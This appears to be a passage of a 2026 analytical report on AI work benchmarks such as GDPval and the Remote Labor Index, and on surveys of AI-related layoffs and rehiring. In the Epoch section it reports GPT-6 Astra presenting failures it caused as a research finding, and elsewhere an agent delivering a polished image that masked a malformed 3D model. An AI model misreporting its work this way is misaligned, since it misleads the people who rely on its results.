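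Everyone in this pilot had an AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse, and nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot compared one model with another, so it can't show how much faster either is than working by hand. It also used a single task whose result a computer can measure in seconds, which is the kind of work AI does best. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse on problems that required strategic judgment.

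The same limitation applies to METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if it includes models from other companies.

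Ordinary firms seem to have gained less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of coding, project management and meetings from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of software tasks firms completed rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

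The extra code was delayed in review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. One would expect this from the judgments of METR's maintainers, because if colleagues find fault with half of the code that passes the tests, writing more of it gives them more work.

Chen and Stratton's results depend on early and late adopters being likely to have developed alike otherwise. The results also average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely used the agents, and the data end before the release of Fable 5 and its successors. Better models may write code that needs less correction, and firms may find quicker ways to review it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. However, few firms have Anthropic's staff or its early access to new models.

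The firms in the study don't seem to have replaced many people with agents. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

A firm that cuts engineers because AI writes more of its code could therefore worsen its review backlog, since the people it dismisses may be the ones who know the code well enough to check it. Under a rule like Shopify's, a team that wants another engineer might do better to show how much code is waiting for review than to argue about whether AI can write code.

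## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: two tests built from paid work

The output of most jobs is harder to test than code. In autumn 2025, two groups published benchmarks based on many kinds of professional work, and their results seemed contradictory. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts judged the best model's work to be at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects.

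GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between the two tests isn't explained by the groups having tested different sets of models. A manager could have quoted either number in an argument about hiring.

### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. These occupations, such as accounting and law, account for a large share of wages and consist mostly of computer work. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished version, and often reference files. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

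The model gets the same request and files and produces its own version. Another expert from the occupation then compares the two without being told which is the AI's, and either picks the better one or calls it a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert picked the AI's version or called a tie.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% is below parity with professionals if there are any ties. For example, if a fifth of the comparisons are ties, an AI exactly as good as the professionals will win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%.

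The rate also measures preference, not whether the work is usable. The AI may lose because its report has a clumsy layout or because the total is wrong. To win, it only has to beat one professional's version, which may also have faults.

### How the Remote Labor Index judges whole projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the test material for *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers. They advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and recruited 358 people who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there. These freelancers sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. After checking 550 projects and adding some from other sources, the researchers ended up with 240. Each has the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few had taken over 100 hours.

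The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, and work that nobody can judge on the spot, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. The index therefore omits some of the work AI does best and some it does badly, so its score is a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI could take over.

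Evaluators read the brief, open the AI's deliverable and the professional's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. It has to satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version does. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because almost every project would fail. The researchers' further checks are a better reason to trust the result. They checked every pass and re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons, among which they found no project that had wrongly failed. The wrongful failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score. That agent's true score could therefore have been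 around 8%, which would still be low.

The best agent was Manus, from the company Butterfly Effect. The projects it completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or unusable files in 17.6%. Some agents delivered 8-second videos when the client had wanted 8 minutes, and others drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

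### Why the same model could score 39% and 2%

The most obvious difference is what the AI has to make. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many Remote Labor Index projects require 3D models, animation, audio or building plans. The early agents' few successes on the Remote Labor Index included written reports, data collection and code for interactive charts, which are close to what GDPval tests. They also did well on some logos and simple audio editing, so format wasn't the only thing that mattered.

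Projects in the index also tend to have more parts, and all of them have to be good enough. One client wanted a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect who sent an excellent floor plan but unusable pictures of the bathroom would have to do the job again.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI has the same chance of meeting each requirement of a job, regardless of whether it meets the others, and the client accepts the work only if it meets them all.

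| Chance of meeting each requirement | Jobs accepted with 5 requirements | Jobs accepted with 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 39% | 2% |
| 91% | 62% | 15% |
| 96% | 82% | 44% |

In the top row, the same AI does fairly well on small jobs and almost always fails large ones. The last column shows that a modest improvement on each requirement can produce a huge improvement on the whole job. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, so the example can't show how much of the gap this effect explains.

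Project length seems to matter less than one might expect. Projects on the Remote Labor Index took people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when projects were grouped by length, models did no worse on the long ones and, if anything, slightly better. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. METR's time horizons, which assume that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, therefore don't fit this kind of work. The finding is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the number of requirements, since longer projects presumably have more of them.

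Neither test lets the AI discuss the job with the client. Agents on the Remote Labor Index were told "Do not ask any questions". This is a minor handicap when the request specifies a spreadsheet's columns, but a larger one when the client wants an advertisement that builds trust in a brand. The freelancers who made the original deliverables may have shown their clients a sketch first. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the briefs contained enough information to complete the work, but an animator could still misjudge the client's taste.

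This rule may now understate what AI could do in practice. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The model still has room to improve. Scale Labs, which runs the Remote Labor Index evaluations, also has a benchmark that tests whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 65 on that benchmark, while the best model scored about 80.

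The two tests also define success differently, but this can't easily explain why the Remote Labor Index is so much harder, because its standard is more lenient in one respect. On GDPval, an AI loses if an expert finds its work even slightly worse than the professional's. On the index, slightly worse work can pass if a client would accept it, and evaluators had to overlook small omissions that the professional had also made. The index may be stricter in another way, because its evaluators know which version is the AI's and are trained to spot the mistakes AI typically makes.

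### A grants form and an engagement ring

If a model's version of GDPval's risk assessment tool for federal grants beats or ties the professional's version, a grants office manager could reasonably infer that AI can draft such a tool about as well as an experienced professional, given a clear request. The next time the office needs a form or checklist, it should probably have AI write the first draft and a specialist review it.

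The manager would learn much less about whether the office needs its grants specialists. An office may write a tool like this once and then use it for years. The specialists presumably spend more of their time applying it, chasing missing documents and deciding what to do about an applicant whose accounts don't add up, and the task doesn't test any of that work.

In one project from the Remote Labor Index, a client wants to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of its emerald-cut one. The client supplies a photograph and a table of measurements, and the designer must deliver a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5's version, from July 2026, was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety called it unprofessional on closer inspection because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were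 crude.

A jeweler could infer that Fable 5 was useful for showing customers quick ideas, but that a designer still had to make the model. Fable 5's attempt might save the designer some time once the prongs were fixed. A tool can therefore fail the project and still be useful, just as a rejected patch can still save a programmer time.

The jeweler would have to open the 3D file to find the problem, and a manager watching a demo probably wouldn't open it. For the bathroom job, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures.

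### How quickly the scores rose

GDPval scores rose first. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's result tables for GPT-6 Astra no longer included the benchmark, perhaps because scores had little room left to improve.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index took longer to rise. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reported in July that the best score had reached 16.1%; the Center for AI Safety now lists that score as 15.8%. The newest figure comes from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence interval for the automation rate, so the intervals below come from applying a standard formula to 240 projects.

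| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 2% to 8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 17% to 27% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 35% to 48% |

The increase is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models can be. In October, for example, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by the equivalent of one project.

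Part of the increase up to July came from running the models under better conditions. In 2025, researchers capped spending at $30 a project, and the standard session for their computer-use agent lasted an hour. For the July results, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this helped, because agents tend to overrate their own work. A firm that tries a strong model in a chat window for ten minutes may therefore reject a model that would do well with proper tools and a chance to revise its work.

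Within 13 months, the automation rate had risen far above 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues had published evidence from the start that 2.5% would not be a lasting limit. Besides measuring the automation rate, they asked evaluators which of two AI deliverables was closer to being acceptable. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons even while almost all the deliverables were failing, so a manager could have seen that progress was coming, but not how fast.

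Hinchcliffe calculates that the best score has doubled roughly every three months, and warns against extending this trend to 2030. The trend can't continue for long, since two more doublings would take the score above 100%. He also stresses that 41.3% is the share of a selected set of projects, not a forecast of how many jobs will disappear.

The rise in success rates has changed which projects are worth trying with AI. In 2025, an AI deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to produce and took 11.4 minutes to evaluate. If the evaluator's time is worth $40 an hour, each attempt cost about $10. With a 2.5% chance of success, an attempt was worthwhile only on projects priced above about $400, twice the median. If an attempt by Fable 5.2 costs $50 and takes 20 minutes to check, its 41.3% chance of success makes it worthwhile on projects priced above about $150. If the attempt costs $150, the most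 that the Center for AI Safety allowed for Fable 5, the threshold is again about $400. These calculations assume that failed work is worthless and that AI is as likely to succeed on cheap projects as on expensive ones.

The work has to be checked well, and AI can't yet reliably replace people at that. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human results for older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. It gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The judge ranked the models well, so it could help a firm choose between them. But a firm that used its scores to decide how many projects to hand over to AI would have expected two to three times as many successes as human evaluators found.

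The two benchmarks can still lead a buyer to different models. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Opus 5.5 kept a lead on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares the deliverables. He recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks and still uses Opus 5.5 for most of his own work. A firm that needs routine reports could sensibly follow the GDPval-AA ranking, while one that buys complicated design work could follow the Remote Labor Index.

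### How much of the world's work do benchmarks cover?

The best score on JobBench, another benchmark of professional work, was 45.9 in May 2026. By then GPT-5.4 had reached 83% on GDPval, and the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still no higher than 4.2%. These scores measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. But a manager who had seen only one could easily have taken it for AI's general level at office work. The choice of tasks and the passing standard can affect a score at least as much as the choice of model.

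Wang and colleagues also used their mapping of 43 agent benchmarks to estimate how much of the labor market each one covers. The mapping includes 72,342 benchmark tasks and 1,016 occupations. A language model did most of the sorting, and its results matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

GDPval had the widest coverage, even though the researchers used only its 220 public tasks. It covered 47.8% of the work domains and 58.5% of the skills. SWE-bench, with ten times as many tasks, covered 13% of the domains, and all 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5%. These figures are generous, because a benchmark gets credit for a domain if even one of its tasks falls into it. The percentages match a count of 23 broad job families, so GDPval had at least one task in 11 of them.

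The Remote Labor Index appears much narrower, at 21.7% of domains and 17.1% of skills, but Wang and colleagues could map only nine of its projects. Its creators keep 230 of the 240 private so that models can't learn the answers in training. This makes the score more trustworthy but less useful to a particular employer, who can't check whether the test contains anything like the firm's own work. The index does fill a gap in architecture and engineering, where work is 71% digital by Wang and colleagues' estimate but supplied only 0.7% of the benchmark examples they studied. It helps less with legal work, which is 70% digital and supplied 0.3% of the examples, because its creators excluded most legal projects to protect personal information.

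Wang and colleagues want future benchmarks to cover more domains and skills, use more realistic and complex tasks, and score the steps of a task as well as the result. Hua and colleagues care most about whether the next person can use the result.

The Remote Labor Index suggests that scoring work by parts can mislead. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They therefore had evaluators judge the work as a whole. Scores for each step are still useful when a firm is deciding which steps to hand over, but it needs a judgment of the whole to know whether a person still has to finish the job.

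In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests on its own work, which included designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

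In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the test runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The report could have passed a check for a method, results and a conclusion, but someone who knew the subject would have had to redo the experiment.

### From a better score to better results at work

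The best defense of these benchmarks is that they are early indicators and shouldn't be expected to settle a staffing decision. Brand and Burnham (2026) take roughly this view in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, which reviews both tests and a third. They expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession by itself.

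*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) supports the first half of this with evidence from a much larger set of tasks. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. The results showed AI mostly improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If so, a rising score on one good benchmark is a reason to retest related work that the benchmark doesn't include. The jump on the Remote Labor Index from 21.3% to 41.3% in a few weeks looks less gradual. That may be because the index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, so many small improvements can appear all at once.

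None of this establishes that a firm using a higher-scoring model gets better results. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index imagine what a reasonable client would accept, and no real client had to pay for the AI's work or use it. To test this directly, researchers could track AI work after delivery and record how many clients asked for changes, how long the corrections took and whether the clients returned with more work. They could then check, separately for each kind of work, whether models with higher benchmark scores did better on those measures.

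Hong and colleagues think AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest that benchmarks favor work that is easy to grade, that developers sometimes train models for the tests, and that many tests compare new AI with old AI instead of with people. Chen and Stratton's results for coding agents are consistent with this view. But neither source compares a particular model's score with what that model achieved at a firm.

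Epoch offers one small example of a test result that carried over into daily work. Hong and colleagues had to remove a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has since partly automated that step. Epoch already did this task, and its own staff had set the standard, so applying the result to daily work required much less inference than applying a public benchmark score would. More complicated graphics still go to a designer. When Fable 5.1 tried one, with plenty of examples of Epoch's style to copy, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

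## How often firms cut jobs for AI too early

Epoch AI gave its simple charts to a model only after the model had shown it could make them. Many firms seem to cut jobs before they have that kind of evidence. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world about AI and headcount. They concluded in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential* (2026) that firms were cutting staff because of what AI might soon be able to do. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% of the executives reported small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% reported large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people.

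Acting on a forecast can be reasonable. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so a firm that planned only around the AI of late 2025 would have planned badly. But a firm that cuts jobs early has to be right about both whether and when AI will be able to do the work. In a later report, described in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan advised employers not to base staffing decisions on potential "that hasn't been proven yet".

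### What finance chiefs reported

A survey of finance chiefs at almost the same time found far less cutting. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 734 senior finance executives at US firms, collected near the end of 2025. Duke University runs the main survey with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, none of which sells AI or recruitment services. When asked which roles and responsibilities AI had replaced or would replace, half of the executives said none, 6% were unsure, and 44% described at least some replacement.

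On average, the executives attributed almost no change in 2025 employment to AI. For 2026, large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7%, while small firms expected a tiny increase. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers implied a loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026 (confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Davenport and Srinivasan's. If 21% of US firms had each cut a tenth of their staff, about 2% of jobs would have been lost. Part of the gap comes from what the surveys asked. Baslandze and colleagues asked about the effects of *using* AI, so a firm that cut jobs in anticipation of a system it hadn't installed could truthfully answer that AI use had changed nothing. Davenport and Srinivasan's sample was also global and may have included more companies with big plans for AI.

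Press reports overstated how keen the finance chiefs were to cut jobs. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, described the 44% as planning AI-related job cuts, but a firm can replace a responsibility without cutting a job. The "9x" in the headline compares 55,000 layoffs that employers publicly blamed on AI in 2025 with an expected fall in total employment, which can include jobs that firms leave unfilled.

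Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that in a survey by the consultancy KPMG, 9% of chief executives of large US companies planned to cut jobs in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55% expected to hire more.

### Cuts that didn't depend on results

*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a survey by Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce. The rate was nearly the same whether the technology had brought high returns, low returns or losses. If firms had cut jobs after checking that AI worked, those with the best results should have been the most likely to cut jobs.

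The result suggests that many firms decided how much to cut without waiting to see the returns from AI. It doesn't show that the cuts were mistakes, because a firm with poor returns overall might have cut jobs only in the one department where AI worked well, and some firms may have cut jobs too recently to see the benefit. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) cites a possible reason for not waiting from the Gartner analyst Tori Paulman, who told Computerworld that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had been given a savings target to meet through AI. A manager with such a target has to find AI that justifies savings already decided.

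### Who says that firms brought people back

The most widely quoted figure on reversals comes from a survey for SHL, a British company that sells tests for assessing employees and job applicants. The research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 2,036 working adults online in June and July 2026, about half in the US and half in the UK. In the US, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them to return, compared with 13% in the UK.

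In a survey by the staffing company Robert Half, 32% of US hiring managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles (Joshua Hong, *‘AI rebounding’*, Fortune, 2026). Robert Half writes the questions for such surveys and has an independent firm question managers at companies with ten or more people.

Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* cites a third survey, by the software company Orgvue. Recruiting News Network describes a fourth, by Careerminds, a firm that helps laid-off people find work. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) has the only figure here based on staff records, from the workforce analytics company Visier. Each percentage is a share of a different group, so they are easy to confuse.

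| Company | What it sells | Percentage of whom? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL | Staff assessments | 1,029 employed US adults | 19.1% say AI replaced them and their employer asked them back |
| Robert Half | Recruitment | US hiring managers whose organizations cut positions because of AI | 32% reinstated the same or similar roles |
| Orgvue | Workforce planning software | Business leaders who cut jobs because of AI (39% of over 1,000) | 55% call it the wrong decision |
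| Careerminds | Outplacement | 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the past year | 21.4% say AI fully replaced roles without operational problems |
| Visier | Workforce analytics | Employees laid off for any reason, at 142 companies | 5.3% returned to the same employer |

Most of these companies benefit if employers worry about cutting the wrong people. SHL's Lucy Beaumont, for example, blames reversals on employers that automate a role before they have "genuinely assessed the human capability inside it", and SHL sells such assessments. This interest may affect which questions the companies ask and which results they publicize, though it doesn't make the answers false.

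Robert Half's figure is a share of managers, not of jobs, so a company that cut 200 positions and reinstated one would count as a reversal. In Visier's records, people returned at a rate of 5.3%. If each lost job had an independent 5.3% chance of coming back, a company that cut seven jobs would have a 32% chance of restoring at least one. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Visier counted returning people, while Robert Half counted roles that anyone might have filled. Still, a third of firms could easily have reversed some cuts even if most of the jobs never came back.

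The reasons managers gave weren't all faults in the AI, either. While 40% said the role needed knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace and 38% said it needed more human oversight than expected, 39% cited increased demand, the factor that Commonwealth Bank left out. Demand can outgrow a system even when it does everything its buyers expected. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* describes the Canadian version of the survey, in which 33% to 38% of managers cited each of the eight leading reasons. Managers evidently chose several each, so the answers can't show which problem mattered most.

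Orgvue's question is also ambiguous. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the 55% as leaders who admit that "wrong decisions were made" about redundancies. This might mean that they dismissed the wrong people rather than too many.

### Could employers have asked a fifth of US workers back?

SHL's 19.1% can't be right as a rate for the whole workforce. Angelo puts the number of US jobs at about 125 million, so that rate would mean AI had replaced about 24 million people whose employers then wanted them back. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted 214,218 announced US job cuts attributed to AI since 2023. Those people would make up less than 0.2% of the workforce even if employers had asked all of them back. Challenger's count leaves out unannounced cuts, but it would have to leave out more than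 99% of all AI job cuts for SHL's figure to be possible.

In Visier's records, 5.3% of laid-off employees return. At that rate, 24 million returns would require about 450 million layoffs, more than three times the workforce. SHL asked about invitations to return, so some people may have declined. But even if only one in ten had returned, employers would have had to lay off about 45 million people, more than a third of the workforce.

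Random sampling error can't explain the discrepancy, because it is only about 2.4 percentage points for a sample of 1,029 people. Respondents may have interpreted the question broadly. SmarterArticles paraphrases it as having been "laid off or replaced by AI" and then asked back, and someone might say yes after an ordinary temporary layoff or after losing a single project. Some people also click through online surveys without reading carefully. Careless answers distort the estimate most when the true rate is very low, because almost every mistake then adds a false case.

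Joshua Hong's article has a different claim in its headline, that nearly 20% of US workers *replaced by AI* are being asked back. That would be far more plausible, but SHL didn't measure it. Its 19.1% is a share of all US respondents. The survey also excluded anyone out of work, including people who had been replaced by AI and not asked back.

SHL's questions about returning are more useful because they give some idea of what a reversal costs. Of those asked back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees about their future, and 8% wouldn't return on any terms. These are opening demands, not agreed contracts, but a firm that counts a departed employee's whole salary as a saving should allow for possibly having to pay more to rehire them.

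### Ford: AI needed the engineers

Ford's reversal was one of the best known of 2026. Its automated quality systems had fallen short of expectations, and in June the carmaker revealed that it had put about 350 veteran engineers to work finding weak points in its vehicles before parts reached the factory floor. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, admitted that the company had "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements.

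Ford assumed this without testing it. Design requirements describe what a part has to do, but they presumably leave out much of what engineers have learned from parts that met the requirements and still broke. Ford would also have been slow to notice the mistake, because a part can pass inspection and then fail a year after the car is sold.

According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford hired, promoted or brought back 350 engineers over three years, and many, but not all, were former employees. Reports that Ford "rehired" 350 engineers are therefore exaggerated. Illingworth writes that Ford had let go of the veterans who used to do the checks, but it is unclear how many left because of AI, and those who were promoted had never left. The case is good evidence that Ford expected too much of AI, but much weaker evidence that it fired 350 people because of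 it.

Ford has since come top among mainstream brands in the J.D. Power study of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years, according to Illingworth. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, says that lower warranty and recall costs are saving hundreds of millions of dollars. A spokesperson called AI "an important part of our quality gains" alongside the teams' expertise, according to Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*. Ford used AI and the engineers at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. But the headlines don't give managers a reason to remove AI from quality control, because Ford still uses it there.

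### IBM: AI did its task and hiring still grew

In 2023 IBM paused hiring for jobs it thought AI might do. Its AI agent for human resources, AskHR, now answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person. But in February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the US, including for "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do".

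IBM's AskHR did its task well, so IBM doesn't belong on the list of firms that regretted relying on AI. Ford brought in people to make up for a system's weaknesses, whereas IBM decided to hire more people even though its system worked. IBM could therefore correctly predict that AI can answer most HR questions and still not know how many junior staff it would want three years later. The earlier pause was also easy to undo, because IBM could advertise the posts without having to win back people it had dismissed.

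IBM's tripling means little without the starting number, and IBM sells AI, so it has a reason to present automation and hiring as compatible. Its 94% is a share of questions, not of work, just as Klarna's figure is a share of chats. If each of the remaining 6% of questions takes a person 15 times as long as a routine one, those questions account for about half of the original workload.

Illingworth argues that Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank made the same mistake: they counted what the automation produced and ignored what people had been handling. This describes Ford fairly well. It fits Commonwealth Bank less well, because the bank mainly misjudged demand, and there is little sign that IBM miscounted anything.

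### When AI isn't the real reason

A firm can blame AI for a layoff it would have made anyway. In that case there may have been no capability check to get wrong, and if the firm later rehires, it hasn't learned anything about AI.

In Challenger's monthly count, employers cited AI for 142,393 announced US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Total cuts fell 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that Challenger records the reasons employers give and doesn't investigate what caused each cut. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told the magazine that the labor data show no sign of AI replacing workers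 en masse.

Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Nobody can test the AI of 2030 yet, so the plan is a forecast, and the company can still change it.

Money is another motive. Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to cut jobs to free up cash, at a time when both were spending heavily on AI infrastructure. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements at US public companies. Some of these companies began laying people off before they invested in AI, to free up capital. AI causes such layoffs in one sense, but a firm can make them without believing that AI can do the departing employees' work.

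Firms may also blame AI for layoffs because it sounds better than admitting to weak sales. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but also some real displacement. Blaming AI usually fails to impress investors. Ma and his colleagues found that share prices barely moved on average after AI-related layoff announcements, although shares in the payments company Block jumped.

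### New York's empty checkbox

US employers generally have to warn the authorities before a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none ticked it.

Nationally, employers attributed about 4.5% of announced job cuts to AI in 2025. If the same share of New York's notices had involved AI, about seven companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because a few very large layoffs could account for much of the national figure. But no company ticked it, which suggests either that AI played little part in New York's mass layoffs or that some employers give the state a different explanation from the one they give the public.

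The form gave employers room to leave the automation box empty. The legislature hadn't changed the underlying law, so employers might reasonably have wondered whether they had to answer. The form also didn't define automation or make clear whether it had to be the only cause of the layoffs. An employer that expects a lawsuit or questions from its staff has a reason to leave the box empty, and one that wants to look modern has a reason to mention AI to investors. The notices are therefore weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs, but stronger evidence that employers' public explanations shouldn't be taken at face value.

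New disclosure requirements may improve the records. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, California passed a law in September 2026 that requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. New York lawmakers have proposed annual reports that would also cover hiring and positions left unfilled. Layoff notices miss those positions because a rule like Shopify's prevents hiring without laying anyone off.

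### Successes that nobody announces

News reports probably exaggerate how often automation fails. A firm that automates a job well and waits for the employee to retire has nothing to announce, whereas Klarna's change of course made headlines around the world. In Careerminds' survey, which includes less publicized cases, 21.4% of HR leaders reported full replacement without operational problems, and another 66.1% said that AI had successfully replaced only some of the roles. The respondents had made layoffs and may not want to admit mistakes, but their answers don't suggest that automation usually fails.

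Some failures also go unreported. Beaumont told Bussewitz that a company whose shareholders liked the original cuts may rehire quietly. The unreported failures and unreported successes may not balance out, so a count of news stories can't show whether firms usually cut too early. The surveys cover jobs that firms cut, so they can't show how often firms kept or filled a job that AI could have done.

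Researchers could get a much better estimate by taking a random sample of AI-related job cuts when firms announce them and checking two years later who was doing the work, whether the firm had filled similar roles with employees or contractors, and whether customers were getting worse service. They would also need a comparison group of cuts made for other reasons. Visier found that the rate at which laid-off people return had been fairly stable since 2018, years before ChatGPT, so some of today's "AI boomerangs" would probably have happened without AI.

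## A better procedure for deciding whether to automate a role

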